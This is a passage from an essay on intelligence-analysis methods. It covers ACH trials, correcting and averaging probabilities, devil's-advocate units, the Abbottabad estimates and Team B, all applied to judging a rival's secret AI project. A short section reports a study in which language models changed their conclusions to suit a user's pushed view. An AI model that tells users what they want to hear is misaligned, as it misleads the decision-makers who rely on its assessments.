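| Chose the correct tribe as most likely | 36 percent | 33 percent |
| Took account of the tribes' shares of the population | 12 percent | 52 percent |
| Correlation between how useful they rated each fact and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |
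| Final conclusion matched their own preceding work | 64 percent | 100 percent of the 16 who could be checked |

The analysts trained in ACH were much better at recognizing which facts were informative, but this skill did not improve their accuracy. Among untrained analysts, those who recognized the informative facts also gave more accurate probabilities. Mandel and his coauthors tentatively suggest that ACH directs attention to one piece of evidence at a time and then combines the pieces with a crude sum.

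The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that ACH makes analysts less accurate. It does limit how much ACH could have helped, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in ACH's favor to 0.11 against it. But neither group did well, which makes the task a poor way to compare the two methods. Even after the researchers corrected the sums, the analysts' probabilities were only slightly better than the same numbers shuffled among the tribes.

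Most of the trained analysts also didn't follow the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied on negative ratings alone, as step 5 requires, and 19 counted evidence on both sides. The trial therefore measured ACH as newly trained analysts use it. Strict use might give different results, though the analysts had good reason to break the rule, because it discards relevant evidence.

### Uncertain and overlapping evidence

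Analysts rarely receive exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on evidence closer to what analysts actually see. The participants were 227 Canadians with university degrees, none of them analysts. In each of six cases, they assessed whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check in which one answer was rated "likely" or "highly likely", plus two informants graded with NATO's letter and number codes for reliability and credibility.

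These cases had no true answer, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether people were consistent. Each participant first said what probability they attached to each phrase and code. The researchers used those figures to work out what the evidence implied on that person's own reading.

ACH did not help on any measure. Both groups gave probabilities far too close to 50–50. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities 33 points away from 50–50 on average, but they moved only 13 points. When a second case repeated the first with the two answers swapped, the ACH group's probabilities differed by 22 points on average and the other group's by 18, a gap of borderline statistical significance.

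ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When they rated an informant as no better than a coin toss, that informant still had roughly 30 percent of the effect on their matrix that a completely reliable source would have had. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three such informants could cancel out one who is completely reliable. Estimates about AI projects face the same danger, because rumors of breakthroughs are common and well-placed sources are rare.

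Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin and published the same year. People playing the part of analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Afterwards their answers were less coherent, and averages of their answers were less accurate. The participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and they made this mistake more often when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. In the data center case, one product launch may explain all three original clues, but a matrix gives each clue its own row, which could lead an analyst to count the launch three times.

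Older studies were small and gave mixed results. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, tested structured methods on analysts at military intelligence centers in 2000. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of his two experiments and had little effect in the other. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported Folker's conclusion that the profession would benefit from more structure. In a 2008 study of 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants without analysis experience but not among experienced ones, partly because the experienced group was already less biased.

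### Whether analysts have the bias that ACH treats

*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports a test for confirmation bias in 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Participants received completed matrices, designed so that their answers would show how they had combined the ratings. Two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each explanation. Nineteen percent relied only on supporting evidence, the bias that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is meant to correct, and 15 percent relied only on conflicting evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of the balanced group changed their answer when they learned that some of the evidence was unreliable, but only a third of those who used conflicting evidence alone did.

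The researchers had supplied the ratings, so the study can't detect bias that enters earlier, when an analyst decides what a clue means or which data center to watch. A mistaken belief about an AI project would probably form at those points. Dhami and her coauthors summarize a separate study of 191 law students, in which participants could choose what further evidence to collect about a suspect. Those with ACH training did no better than those who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect.

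Dhami and her coauthors also tested the layout of the matrix on 161 people, mostly students. With the explanations in columns, as in ACH, 62 percent relied only on supporting evidence, compared with 39 percent when the explanations were in rows. If later studies confirm this result, agencies could improve the method with little effort by putting the explanations in rows.

Looser methods may also do better. In one online experiment, people using TRACE, a web application that lets users choose their own path through a problem, reasoned better than people who worked unaided or followed a fixed sequence of steps. But the experiment measured the quality of reasoning rather than the accuracy of probabilities, and the participants were online workers.

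### What did reduce error

The British trial also tested two corrections that somebody else can make after the analysts have finished.

One remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 100 percent. When people judge several explanations separately, they tend to give each too high a probability, which is why the totals in the trial reached 154 and 177 percent. Suppose an analyst in the data center case gives 70 percent to a secret project, 50 percent to a commercial launch and 40 percent to growth in customers, for a total of 160 percent. A leader who heard only the first figure might order an attack, because it is above the 60 percent strike threshold in the earlier example. Dividing each figure by 1.6 lowers the probability of a secret project to about 44 percent, which is below the threshold.

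Mandel and colleagues used a slightly different correction, which finds the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 100 percent. It cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Simple division would have cut it to 0.13. When analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, the two probabilities added up to about 100 percent without correction. Adding up separate probabilities for several ways in which an AI project might be dangerous is therefore likely to exaggerate the total danger. Analysts can check the total by also estimating directly whether the project is dangerous.

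The other correction is to average several people's answers. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all fifty analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61 percent below its original level. Most of the improvement came from the first two or three people, so even an agency with few AI specialists could use this method.

These figures come from one task with one right answer. The averaging result needs careful interpretation, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, by pulling extreme guesses toward the middle. Only the real analysts' averages ranked the tribes more accurately, which is better evidence that the group knew something. Averaging also does not correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as trusting the same misleading intercept.

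Agencies can also recalibrate, which means adjusting new forecasts to correct a known bias in old ones. Mandel and Barnes (2014) showed that moving intelligence analysts' underconfident forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent removed much of the bias. This requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which no agency is likely to have for secret AI projects. A correction borrowed from another subject could do harm. If analysts are overconfident about AI, as the officials in Friedman's survey were about world affairs, pushing their forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent would lead to more mistaken strikes.

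US agencies have also run a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on their forecasts and see the combined result. A 2018 comparison found the market substantially more accurate than conventional forecasts on the same questions. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to tell.

Training in probability can help. In a 2015 experiment by Mandel, analysts judged the probabilities of two opposite answers to each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53 percent always chose the answer they had judged more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, using diagrams that turn probabilities into counts of cases, 83 percent did. Dhami, Belton and Mandel also point to a video game that explains confirmation bias and gives players feedback on their own bias. One session reduced the bias for at least two months. But consistency and resistance to one bias are only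 parts of accuracy, and neither result comes from a problem as uncertain as assessing a rival's AI program.

### What the agencies know, and the case for the defense

In 2014, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists at US agencies and found that none of the agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or whether the techniques improved their work. Agencies graded samples of their reports, but not for accuracy. A decade after the law changed, the government was still training people in methods it had barely tested.

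The RAND team reviewed 63 intelligence papers. Six of 29 CIA assessments explicitly used a structured technique, as did eight of 20 papers in a mixed sample from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces estimates for all the agencies, centered on one. The reviewers judged that papers using the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue.

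This is the best evidence in the techniques' favor, but the sample was small and the result depends on the reviewers' own judgment. All the papers that used the techniques dealt with open questions about the future, such as a country's stability, rather than questions of present fact, such as whether a building houses a secret AI project.

Defenders of ACH object that the experiments are too neat, because real analysts don't receive a complete list of explanations or exact percentages. The researchers reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is reasonable for the steps that weigh evidence, but not for the first step, listing the possible explanations. The trial gave the analysts all four tribes, and nearly all of the analysts listed all four. In the data center case, the most useful thing an analyst could do might be to think of the product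 launch as an explanation. The trials did not test whether ACH helps with that, but the RAND review gives some reason to think that structured techniques can.

The training was also very short, at half a day, but it was the organization's own course, so the result is a fair guide to what agencies get from their training. Longer training might teach analysts to follow step 5 faithfully, which would mean discarding more evidence.

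Heuer argued in 2009 that accuracy was the wrong standard and that the quality of the analysis was a better one. A matrix records the analyst's ratings, so a second team can see which one it disputes, and a skeptical official can ask why the sales staff got a −1. That is useful before a strike, but only if the matrix shows the analyst's actual reasoning. In the trial, the final conclusions of 9 of the 25 ACH users didn't match their own matrix. A briefer who showed a leader one of those matrices would have given reasons that the analyst hadn't followed.

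The techniques also take time, and analysts on short deadlines often skip them. An agency could keep the list of explanations and the matrix as a record, drop the rule that counts only the evidence against each explanation, and have three or more analysts give probabilities separately before anyone corrects and averages them. The evidence supports this combination better than it supports ACH as taught, although none of these studies tested all the parts together.

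### Language models as analysts

Researchers have begun using language models for this work, and much of the testing concerns how good the output looks. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that helps an analyst compare two competing judgments and check them against a collection of documents. Its evaluation consists of worked scenarios and expert comments, and does not measure whether users reach better conclusions.

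*Before the Action* (2026) describes a larger test, with 15 models and 988 cases. Each model generates hypotheses once in a single pass and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. US agencies had not made this comparison for their own staff when RAND asked. The test measures the quality of the hypotheses, while the human trials left out hypothesis generation.

An article described by the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the US intelligence community's own standards and compared them with human analysts. The models earned some of their highest marks for considering alternatives and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions. A matrix filled in by such a model could list every sensible explanation and read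 well, while its ratings rested on a poor grasp of which sources to trust.

A model may also tell its user what the user wants to hear. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when pushed toward a particular answer. An agency that picked the model with the best test scores could therefore end up with the one most likely to change its answer to suit a minister already convinced that the rival is close to a breakthrough. The agency could easily check for this by asking the same question twice, with the slant reversed the second time, and comparing the answers.

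With models, an agency could also collect and average a thousand estimates in an afternoon. But a thousand runs of one model share its training and blind spots, so their agreement would add as little evidence as agreement from a second team that copied the first.

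## Red cells and devil's advocates in experiments and real decisions

With structured techniques such as ACH, analysts test their own judgments. Governments have also tried giving that job to other people. In experiments, groups usually make better plans when disagreement is organized than when members quietly agree, although people told to disagree provoke less new thinking than people who actually disagree. Organized disagreement has worked less well in real decisions, because leaders have heard reasonable challenges and carried on as before.

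### Three kinds of challenger

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where from the late sixteenth century an official collected every argument against declaring a candidate a saint. In the hypothetical data center case, the advocate would insist that a product launch explains all the clues and make the analysts show why it doesn't. This helps when nobody has examined a conclusion because everybody shares it. But an advocate who reads the same file as everyone else won't discover that someone mistranslated the intercepted message.

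A red cell can instead imitate the rival. The "red" comes from Cold War groups that played the Soviet side. Members ask what the rival's leaders want, fear and know, which helps counter mirror imaging, the assumption that the rival thinks as we do. For example, people playing a rival company might point out that they would stop publishing as soon as competitors began copying their papers. The method depends on how well the players know the people they imitate.

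A review team goes back to the evidence and makes its own probability estimate. It can catch a misdated satellite image, or notice that two reports rely on the same source but describe it differently. It is less likely to catch an assumption that its members share with the first team.

Real units mix these roles. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review for the Israeli research institute INSS of an insiders' history of Israel's unit, lists four approaches: devil's advocacy, a "shadow" approach, alternative thinking and peer review. The approach affects how readers should interpret the result. If a review team puts the chance of a secret project at 40 percent, that is its estimate, but the same figure from a devil's advocate may only be the lowest they could defend.

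### Dissent in the laboratory

Most of the early experiments compared three ways for a group to make a decision. Under consensus, members talk until they agree. Under devil's advocacy, some members propose a plan and the others attack it without offering one of their own. Under dialectical inquiry, the others build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep.

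In 1986 Schweiger and two colleagues found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups using either form of conflict did significantly better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Arguing seems to have let groups use what their members already knew.

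Later studies disagree about which form is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, though the groups took longer to plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management game. The results favored dialectical inquiry, and participants also liked it best, contrary to earlier results. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize past research as showing that both forms work better than relying on expert advice without any conflict.

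These results concern the quality of business plans, which aren't true or false in the way that an estimate about a data center is. They support the idea that a challenge leads to better-examined assumptions, but they don't show that it makes a probability more accurate. Conflict also has drawbacks in real organizations. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) studied two samples of top management teams and found that conflict had contradictory effects on decision quality, consensus and how members felt about the outcome.

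The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether dissent works if the dissenter is acting. In one of her experiments, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, groups decided how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favored a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups another member, person B, argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that B meant it or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments and used the same ones in both versions, so only B's apparent sincerity differed. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The assigned advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held.

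Perhaps people discounted the advocate because they couldn't tell what the advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by adding groups that knew whether the advocate's true opinion matched or contradicted the assigned role. They also counted and rated the solutions people produced, whereas the earlier study had looked only at their thoughts. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate, including the one whose true opinion matched the role.

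In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a real dissenter frees others from the majority view, even when the dissenter is wrong. This helps discussion, but it has a drawback before a strike because a wrong dissenter may also win the argument.

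The two sets of experiments are compatible. An assigned critic is probably better than none, and a sincere one is better still. An agency can't order analysts to disagree sincerely, but it could ask them for private estimates before they meet and choose the challenger from those who already doubt the majority's view.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose military intelligence directorate, Aman, had judged an attack unlikely. The investigating commission recommended a permanent unit to challenge Aman's assessments. Israelis often call the unit *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic expression for the opposite view.

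The insiders' history reviewed by INSS describes difficulties that have lasted for five decades. The unit's job is to upset people, which damages its relations with the analysts it must work with. Its staff often know less about a subject than the analysts do and can miss details. The analysts' assessments are also often too vague to challenge, because they combine several arguments or don't commit to any. The historians found that the unit's effectiveness rose and fell with how much the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit. Attempts to set up similar units in Israel's other intelligence services mostly failed.

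The unit was right in one important case, but the navy did not act on its assessment. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's missile defenses were off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such weapons. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the devil's advocate had argued from existing reports that Hezbollah did have Iranian anti-ship missiles.

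Something similar happened over Gaza. In 2017 the unit drafted a scenario in which Hamas broke through the border fence and captured five Israeli communities as well as military posts. Aman's officers were skeptical, according to ICGS, an Israeli research group. They argued that even if Hamas had plans, it did not intend to carry them out and was not ready to.

By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head argued four times in one week against the common view that Hamas was deterred. He wrote papers on September 21 and 26, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day at a debate in front of the head of Aman, ten days before Hamas attacked on October 7. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because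 Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He says his papers went to all the decision-makers in the military and the government.

This account rests largely on a letter the officer wrote that December, when he had a strong incentive to stress his own foresight. His central claim, as reported, was also less specific than a warning of a mass ground assault. But he had the access that challengers usually lack, and the prevailing view did not change. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Hanauer and Connell (2024) think the unit was far too small, but doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded the leadership.

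A sincere dissenter did no better. A noncommissioned officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit, whom the press calls V, warned that Hamas had practiced a detailed invasion plan. A lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario sounded imaginary. Ynet's *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that nobody in V's chain of command passed the warning to the head of Aman. V had concrete evidence but no access to Aman's leadership. The head of the devil's advocate unit had that access but, in the published accounts, argued mainly from regional politics. A single briefing that combined their arguments would have been harder to dismiss.

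Hanauer and Connell found no request from a senior official for a skeptical review of the intelligence on Gaza before the morning of the attack. Israel's chief of staff ordered one that morning, after he was woken at 3:30 a.m. and told of alarming signs.

*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) offers a reason why the warnings failed. It argues that whether leaders challenge, discount or ignore a warning depends on their worldviews and political priorities. Israel's leaders had ranked Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Hamas, so the unit was asking them to change a policy as well as a belief. A challenger who says that a rival's AI project is harmless would face the same obstacle if the leader had campaigned on stopping the project.

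The unit was urging more alarm before October 7, when the failure was a missed threat. But a challenger who habitually warns of neglected dangers could make a mistaken strike more likely. The US commission that investigated the Iraq estimate saw this problem in 2005. It faulted Team B, a 1976 exercise in which outsiders reassessed the Soviet threat, for only taking a harder line, and it wanted contrarian teams to do more than that.

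### The American plan of 1974 and the CIA Red Cell

The 1973 war also embarrassed American intelligence, which had judged major hostilities unlikely two days before they began. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, uses declassified papers to explain why he didn't get one.

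Colby's staff interviewed senior managers, and most opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some complained that the role was artificial and pushed whoever held it toward increasingly extreme positions. Nemeth's experiments later partly supported this worry. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the analysts themselves had no grounds to accept. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, said that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume they always are. The staff noticed that managers tended to accept the forms of challenge least likely to have any real effect.

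Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought instead that the challenger should help analysts notice what they had overlooked. He considered the challenger's knowledge less important than having different preconceptions from the analysts. A compromise proposed in February 1975 would have reserved the devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. An estimate that might lead to a strike would meet all three conditions. Marchio found no record that Colby ever acted on the proposal.

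Within two days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet created a small Red Cell. He instructed it to tell him "things others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable, according to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that the cell began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects. Besides imitating rivals, as its name implies, the cell questions assumptions and invents scenarios that ordinary analysts would leave out.

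Marchio treats the Red Cell as a success, and its survival shows that officials found it useful, or at least harmless. Better evidence is hard to find because the cell's job was to provoke thought, not to give authoritative assessments. Its "what if?" papers give no probabilities, so nobody can check them against what happened, and a paper may be worth reading even if its scenario never occurs. Most of the cell's work is also secret, and the senior officials who read it seldom record which paper changed their minds.

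The cell was also productive. Its report on the possibility of Saddam Hussein going into exile, dated March 13, 2003, a week before the invasion of Iraq, was numbered 107. The cell had then existed for eighteen months, yet the agencies were still confident that Iraq had weapons it didn't have. A challenge unit can therefore protect an estimate only if someone assigns it to examine that estimate and gives it enough evidence to work on.

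To measure such a cell's accuracy, an agency could ask it to attach a probability to each challenge to a factual estimate, then check those probabilities against the record years later. Scoring might make the cell more cautious, which would defeat part of its purpose. The agency could avoid this by keeping scored reviews separate from free speculation.

### Abbottabad: one question, many probabilities

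In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial. Agents had followed a man they believed was his courier, but the resident they suspected was bin Laden might have been another fugitive, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Officials held roughly forty intelligence reviews on the question.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates President Obama heard of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The leader of the CIA team put it at up to 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60 percent. Most people were around 80 percent, and a few were at 40 or even 30 percent. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" told to be skeptical. emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), quoting the journalist Bob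 Woodward, attributes an estimate of about 40 percent to Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center.

Obama complained that the discussion produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and he treated the odds as about even. In a television interview that WUSF (2014) broadcast in part, he called it "a 55-45 situation". He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there, but that outcome doesn't show whose estimate was best, because it is compatible with a 40 percent chance as well as a 95 percent one.

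Morell explained that everyone was looking at the same material and that past experience made the difference. He had worked on the Iraq estimate and was wary of partial information. Most of the spread therefore came from differences in temperament and history, and a fifth team reading the same file would have added little.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader should reduce such a spread to a single number. Suppose you draw a marble from one of two urns without knowing which. One has 40 red marbles in 100 and the other has 80, so your chance of drawing red is 60 percent. Treating it as lower gives the first urn extra weight for no reason. Similarly, estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent that seem equally credible average to 69 percent, well above Obama's figure. They suspect that he gave the lowest estimate too much influence or fell back on 50–50, as people often do when a question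 seems hard. They say leaders should be cautious when weighing the consequences, not when estimating the probability.

The difference can decide whether a leader strikes. With the 60 percent strike threshold from the earlier example, a leader who reads the four estimates as 69 percent attacks the data center, and one who reads them as 50 percent waits. Obama ordered the Abbottabad raid at about even odds, so his threshold must have been lower than that.

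The credibility of each estimate also matters. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the Red Team less weight because its instructions biased it downward, though they acknowledge that such a team is sometimes right. Leaving out its 40 percent estimate would raise the average to 78 percent. But they also suggest that the CIA team leader was too involved in the hunt and may have deliberately estimated high to offset the doubters. Leaving out both estimates gives an average of 70 percent, almost the same as the original.

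Their advice makes an assigned skeptic's probability estimate nearly useless, which fits Nemeth's results. A leader should ask a devil's advocate for arguments and an independent review team for a probability. If an agency combines the two roles, the leader can't tell whether an estimate of 40 percent reflects real doubt or the assignment to disagree.

Averaging also needs a common body of evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40. If each knew both facts, both would probably go above 40, so the average of 35 is probably too low. For an AI project, the average can also be too high. One agency may know that the rival is about to launch a product, and another may know that the rival's new chips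 suit customer service better than training. Each finding alone lowers the estimate a little, but together they would lower it much more.

John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* denies that Obama was setting odds at 50–50, and cites Obama's complaint that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty". In Kay's view, the president didn't know who was in the compound, and a more exact average would have misled him. A decision to attack does imply some minimum degree of belief, whether or not anybody states it, which favors Friedman and Zeckhauser. But Kay has a point about presentation, because a leader who hears "69 percent" may mistake it for a measurement.

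Friedman and Zeckhauser partly answer this by asking analysts for a second number they call responsiveness, which is how far the estimate could move within a given time if collection continued. They describe three situations in which the present estimate is 70 percent.

| What analysts could learn in a month | Gain from waiting, with the earlier example's losses |
|---|---|
| Nothing much: equal chances of ending at 60, 70 or 80 percent | 0 |
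| A modest shift: 75 percent chance of ending at 80, 20 percent chance of ending at 50, and 5 percent chance of ruling the threat out | 5 |
| Possible proof: 35 percent chance of confirming the threat, 15 percent chance of ruling it out, otherwise no change | 9 |

The gains in the table assume that the leader can still strike after waiting. In all three cases the leader would hear "70 percent", perhaps with "moderate confidence" attached, but would have no reason to wait in the first case and a strong reason in the third. For a leader considering a strike on an AI project, the most useful question from the Abbottabad debate is what we could know in a month that we don't know now.

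### When a challenge has an effect

None of these cases shows a challenge that clearly reversed a decision.

| Challenge | Reached the leader? | Time left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli unit's scenario of a Hamas breach, 2017 | Reached Aman | Six years | Aman remained skeptical |
| Israeli unit's warnings, September 2023 | Yes, by its head's account | About two weeks | No change |
| V's warning, 2023 | No | Days or weeks | No change |
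| Red Team on Abbottabad, 2011 | Yes | Weeks | Obama's figure was nearer to its estimate than to the average, but the raid went ahead |

V's case shows that a unit needs access to the leader, but the Israeli unit's experience shows that access isn't enough. The history INSS reviews suggests that the unit also needs to have earned the leader's trust beforehand, which it can't do if they first meet during a crisis.

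It is harder to judge when a challenger should step in. In 1974, American officials disagreed about whether this should happen before analysts wrote a paper or once they had a draft, though many wanted it as early as possible. An early challenger can change which explanations the analysts consider, while a late one can only dispute a finished conclusion. Before a strike, the practical deadline for a challenge is well before the final meeting, because by the time of that meeting forces have moved and officials have promised results. An early challenge can still fail, as the 2017 scenario did, if people forget it or if the agency keeps the same view for six years.

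Independence protects challengers from pressure but reduces their knowledge and influence. The Israeli historians call the unit's position a paradox because its authority comes from the institution it has to oppose. A unit entirely outside the agency may not see the raw intelligence, while the members of one inside it depend for promotion on the people they criticize. The Red Cell's position, inside the CIA but outside the main analytical offices, is a reasonable compromise.

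A dissenter's sincere belief has the best support in experiments and the weakest in real decisions. V was sincere and failed, as did the unit's head, who seems to have believed his own warnings. Laboratory participants have no careers at stake and no policy to defend, and they face the dissenter directly. A leader usually hears a dissenter's view through several officials, and by then nobody can tell how firmly the dissenter held it.

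### What a red cell for AI would need

An AI red cell would need people who have built large models. Someone who has run a big training effort can tell whether a pattern of power use looks like one long run or a day's customer traffic, and knows how often engineers call an ordinary result a breakthrough. The Israeli historians warn that the gap in technical skill between their unit and the analysts it reviews is growing, and that trust in automated output is increasing. The gap would be wider still for a secret AI project, where analysts might rely on a model to interpret the evidence and no reviewer could check its interpretation.

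Model builders have their own biases. Many work for or own shares in companies that would gain if a foreign competitor's data center were destroyed. They also tend to believe their field is important, which may lead them to see a decisive advantage where an outsider would see a better product. A cell should therefore include some builders who have left the industry and some people who doubt that AI will transform the balance of power, and it should record everyone's financial interests.

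To play a Chinese AI company convincingly, the cell would need not only builders but also people who know how such companies raise money, what officials ask of them, and what their engineers fear from American export controls. The cell should also have the raw intercepts and images, since a summary already contains the judgment under review. The builders and the people playing the rival should write down separate probabilities before they talk to each other.

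Finally, the cell would need a rule that brings it in automatically. The 1975 criteria would work here. Under them, any estimate whose error could cause very serious harm goes to the cell, and its head briefs the leader in person. The rule has to cover covert sabotage as well as bombing, because officials could otherwise authorize a cyber operation without seeking a second opinion.

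## The archival record of Team B, 1976

The best-documented attempt to check an intelligence estimate with a second team was in 1976, when the CIA let three panels of outsiders read its files on Soviet nuclear forces and write their own assessments. Two panels covered technical questions, and their exchanges with the official analysts went well. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", assessed Soviet leaders' aims. It made some fair criticisms, but the organizers had picked its members for their pessimism, and it sometimes treated a lack of evidence for a threat as a sign that the threat was hidden.

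### How the exercise began

Every year US intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines that could attack the United States. In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated Soviet forces. Many Americans had assumed the estimates ran high, because the "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that alarmed them around 1960 had turned out not to exist.

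*Team B* (Pipes, 1986) gives the fullest insider's account of what followed. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives. He recalls that the CIA also raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 percent of the economy to 11–13 percent, which he thought made the threat look much greater. The new figure could also mean that the Soviets were paying more for the same weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, told President Ford in May 1976 that the agencies had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, but had no reason to change their view of Soviet strength. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, an annotated list of the archival documents, includes his remark. Similarly, an analyst who learns that a rival's AI project costs twice as much as expected can't tell from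 the cost alone whether the project is more capable or just less efficient.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens who assessed the agencies' work, pushed for an outside review. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and several heads of technology companies, and Pipes says it leaned toward skeptics of arms control. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger encouraged the board at first. *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB Thursday, August 7, 1975* (Ober, 1975), a briefing note for Kissinger, records that he had suggested the board send the president its views on strategic estimates.

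The next day the board's chairman, retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., handed Ford a letter. In it he called the 1974 estimate "seriously misleading" (Anderson 1975, *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*). He complained that analysts had averaged the best and worst cases for missile accuracy when the data could support either. He thought Soviet missiles might be accurate enough to have almost ten times the explosive effect on a target that the estimate implied. He also saw no good basis for predicting that American submarines would stay safe through 1985, or that for ten years Soviet air defenses would be unable to stop low-flying bombers.

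Anderson wanted competing analyses of the most important subjects. He also suggested that, where the data were thin, the agencies should make their best case that the country faced a serious problem and their best case that it did not. The exercise that followed asked outsiders only for the case that there was a serious problem.

William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the review, and the agency heads unanimously supported him. He proposed that the board first examine the estimate then in progress, and he ordered an internal study of the CIA's record on air defense, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, later said the study was so damning that the agency could no longer refuse a review. Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defense, gives a political explanation, compatible with Olmer's, in the Los Angeles Times'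 *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*. He writes that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, gave in to pressure from Ford, who faced a right-wing challenger for the Republican nomination, and from Rumsfeld's Pentagon.

The board asked again in April 1976. George Carver, who had warned in 1974 against assuming that majorities are always wrong, drafted the ground rules and sent them to Bush for approval on May 26. Bush wrote on the note, "Let her fly!! OK."

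### The panels and their members

The official side, Team A, consisted of analysts from across the agencies who had already begun the 1976 estimate. The panels worked from the same raw data.

The CIA easily found specialists for the two technical panels, one on whether Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten American missiles in their underground silos and the other on Soviet air defenses. The main official review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee didn't publish the technical panels' findings, but it praised their exchanges with the official analysts and judged that the panels had clearly made a constructive contribution. The objectives panel cited the accuracy panel's report when it concluded that the official estimates had understated Soviet progress.

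The technical panels probably succeeded because both sides could agree on what would count as an answer. A missile lands a measurable distance from its target, so a new test can show whose estimate of its accuracy was closer.

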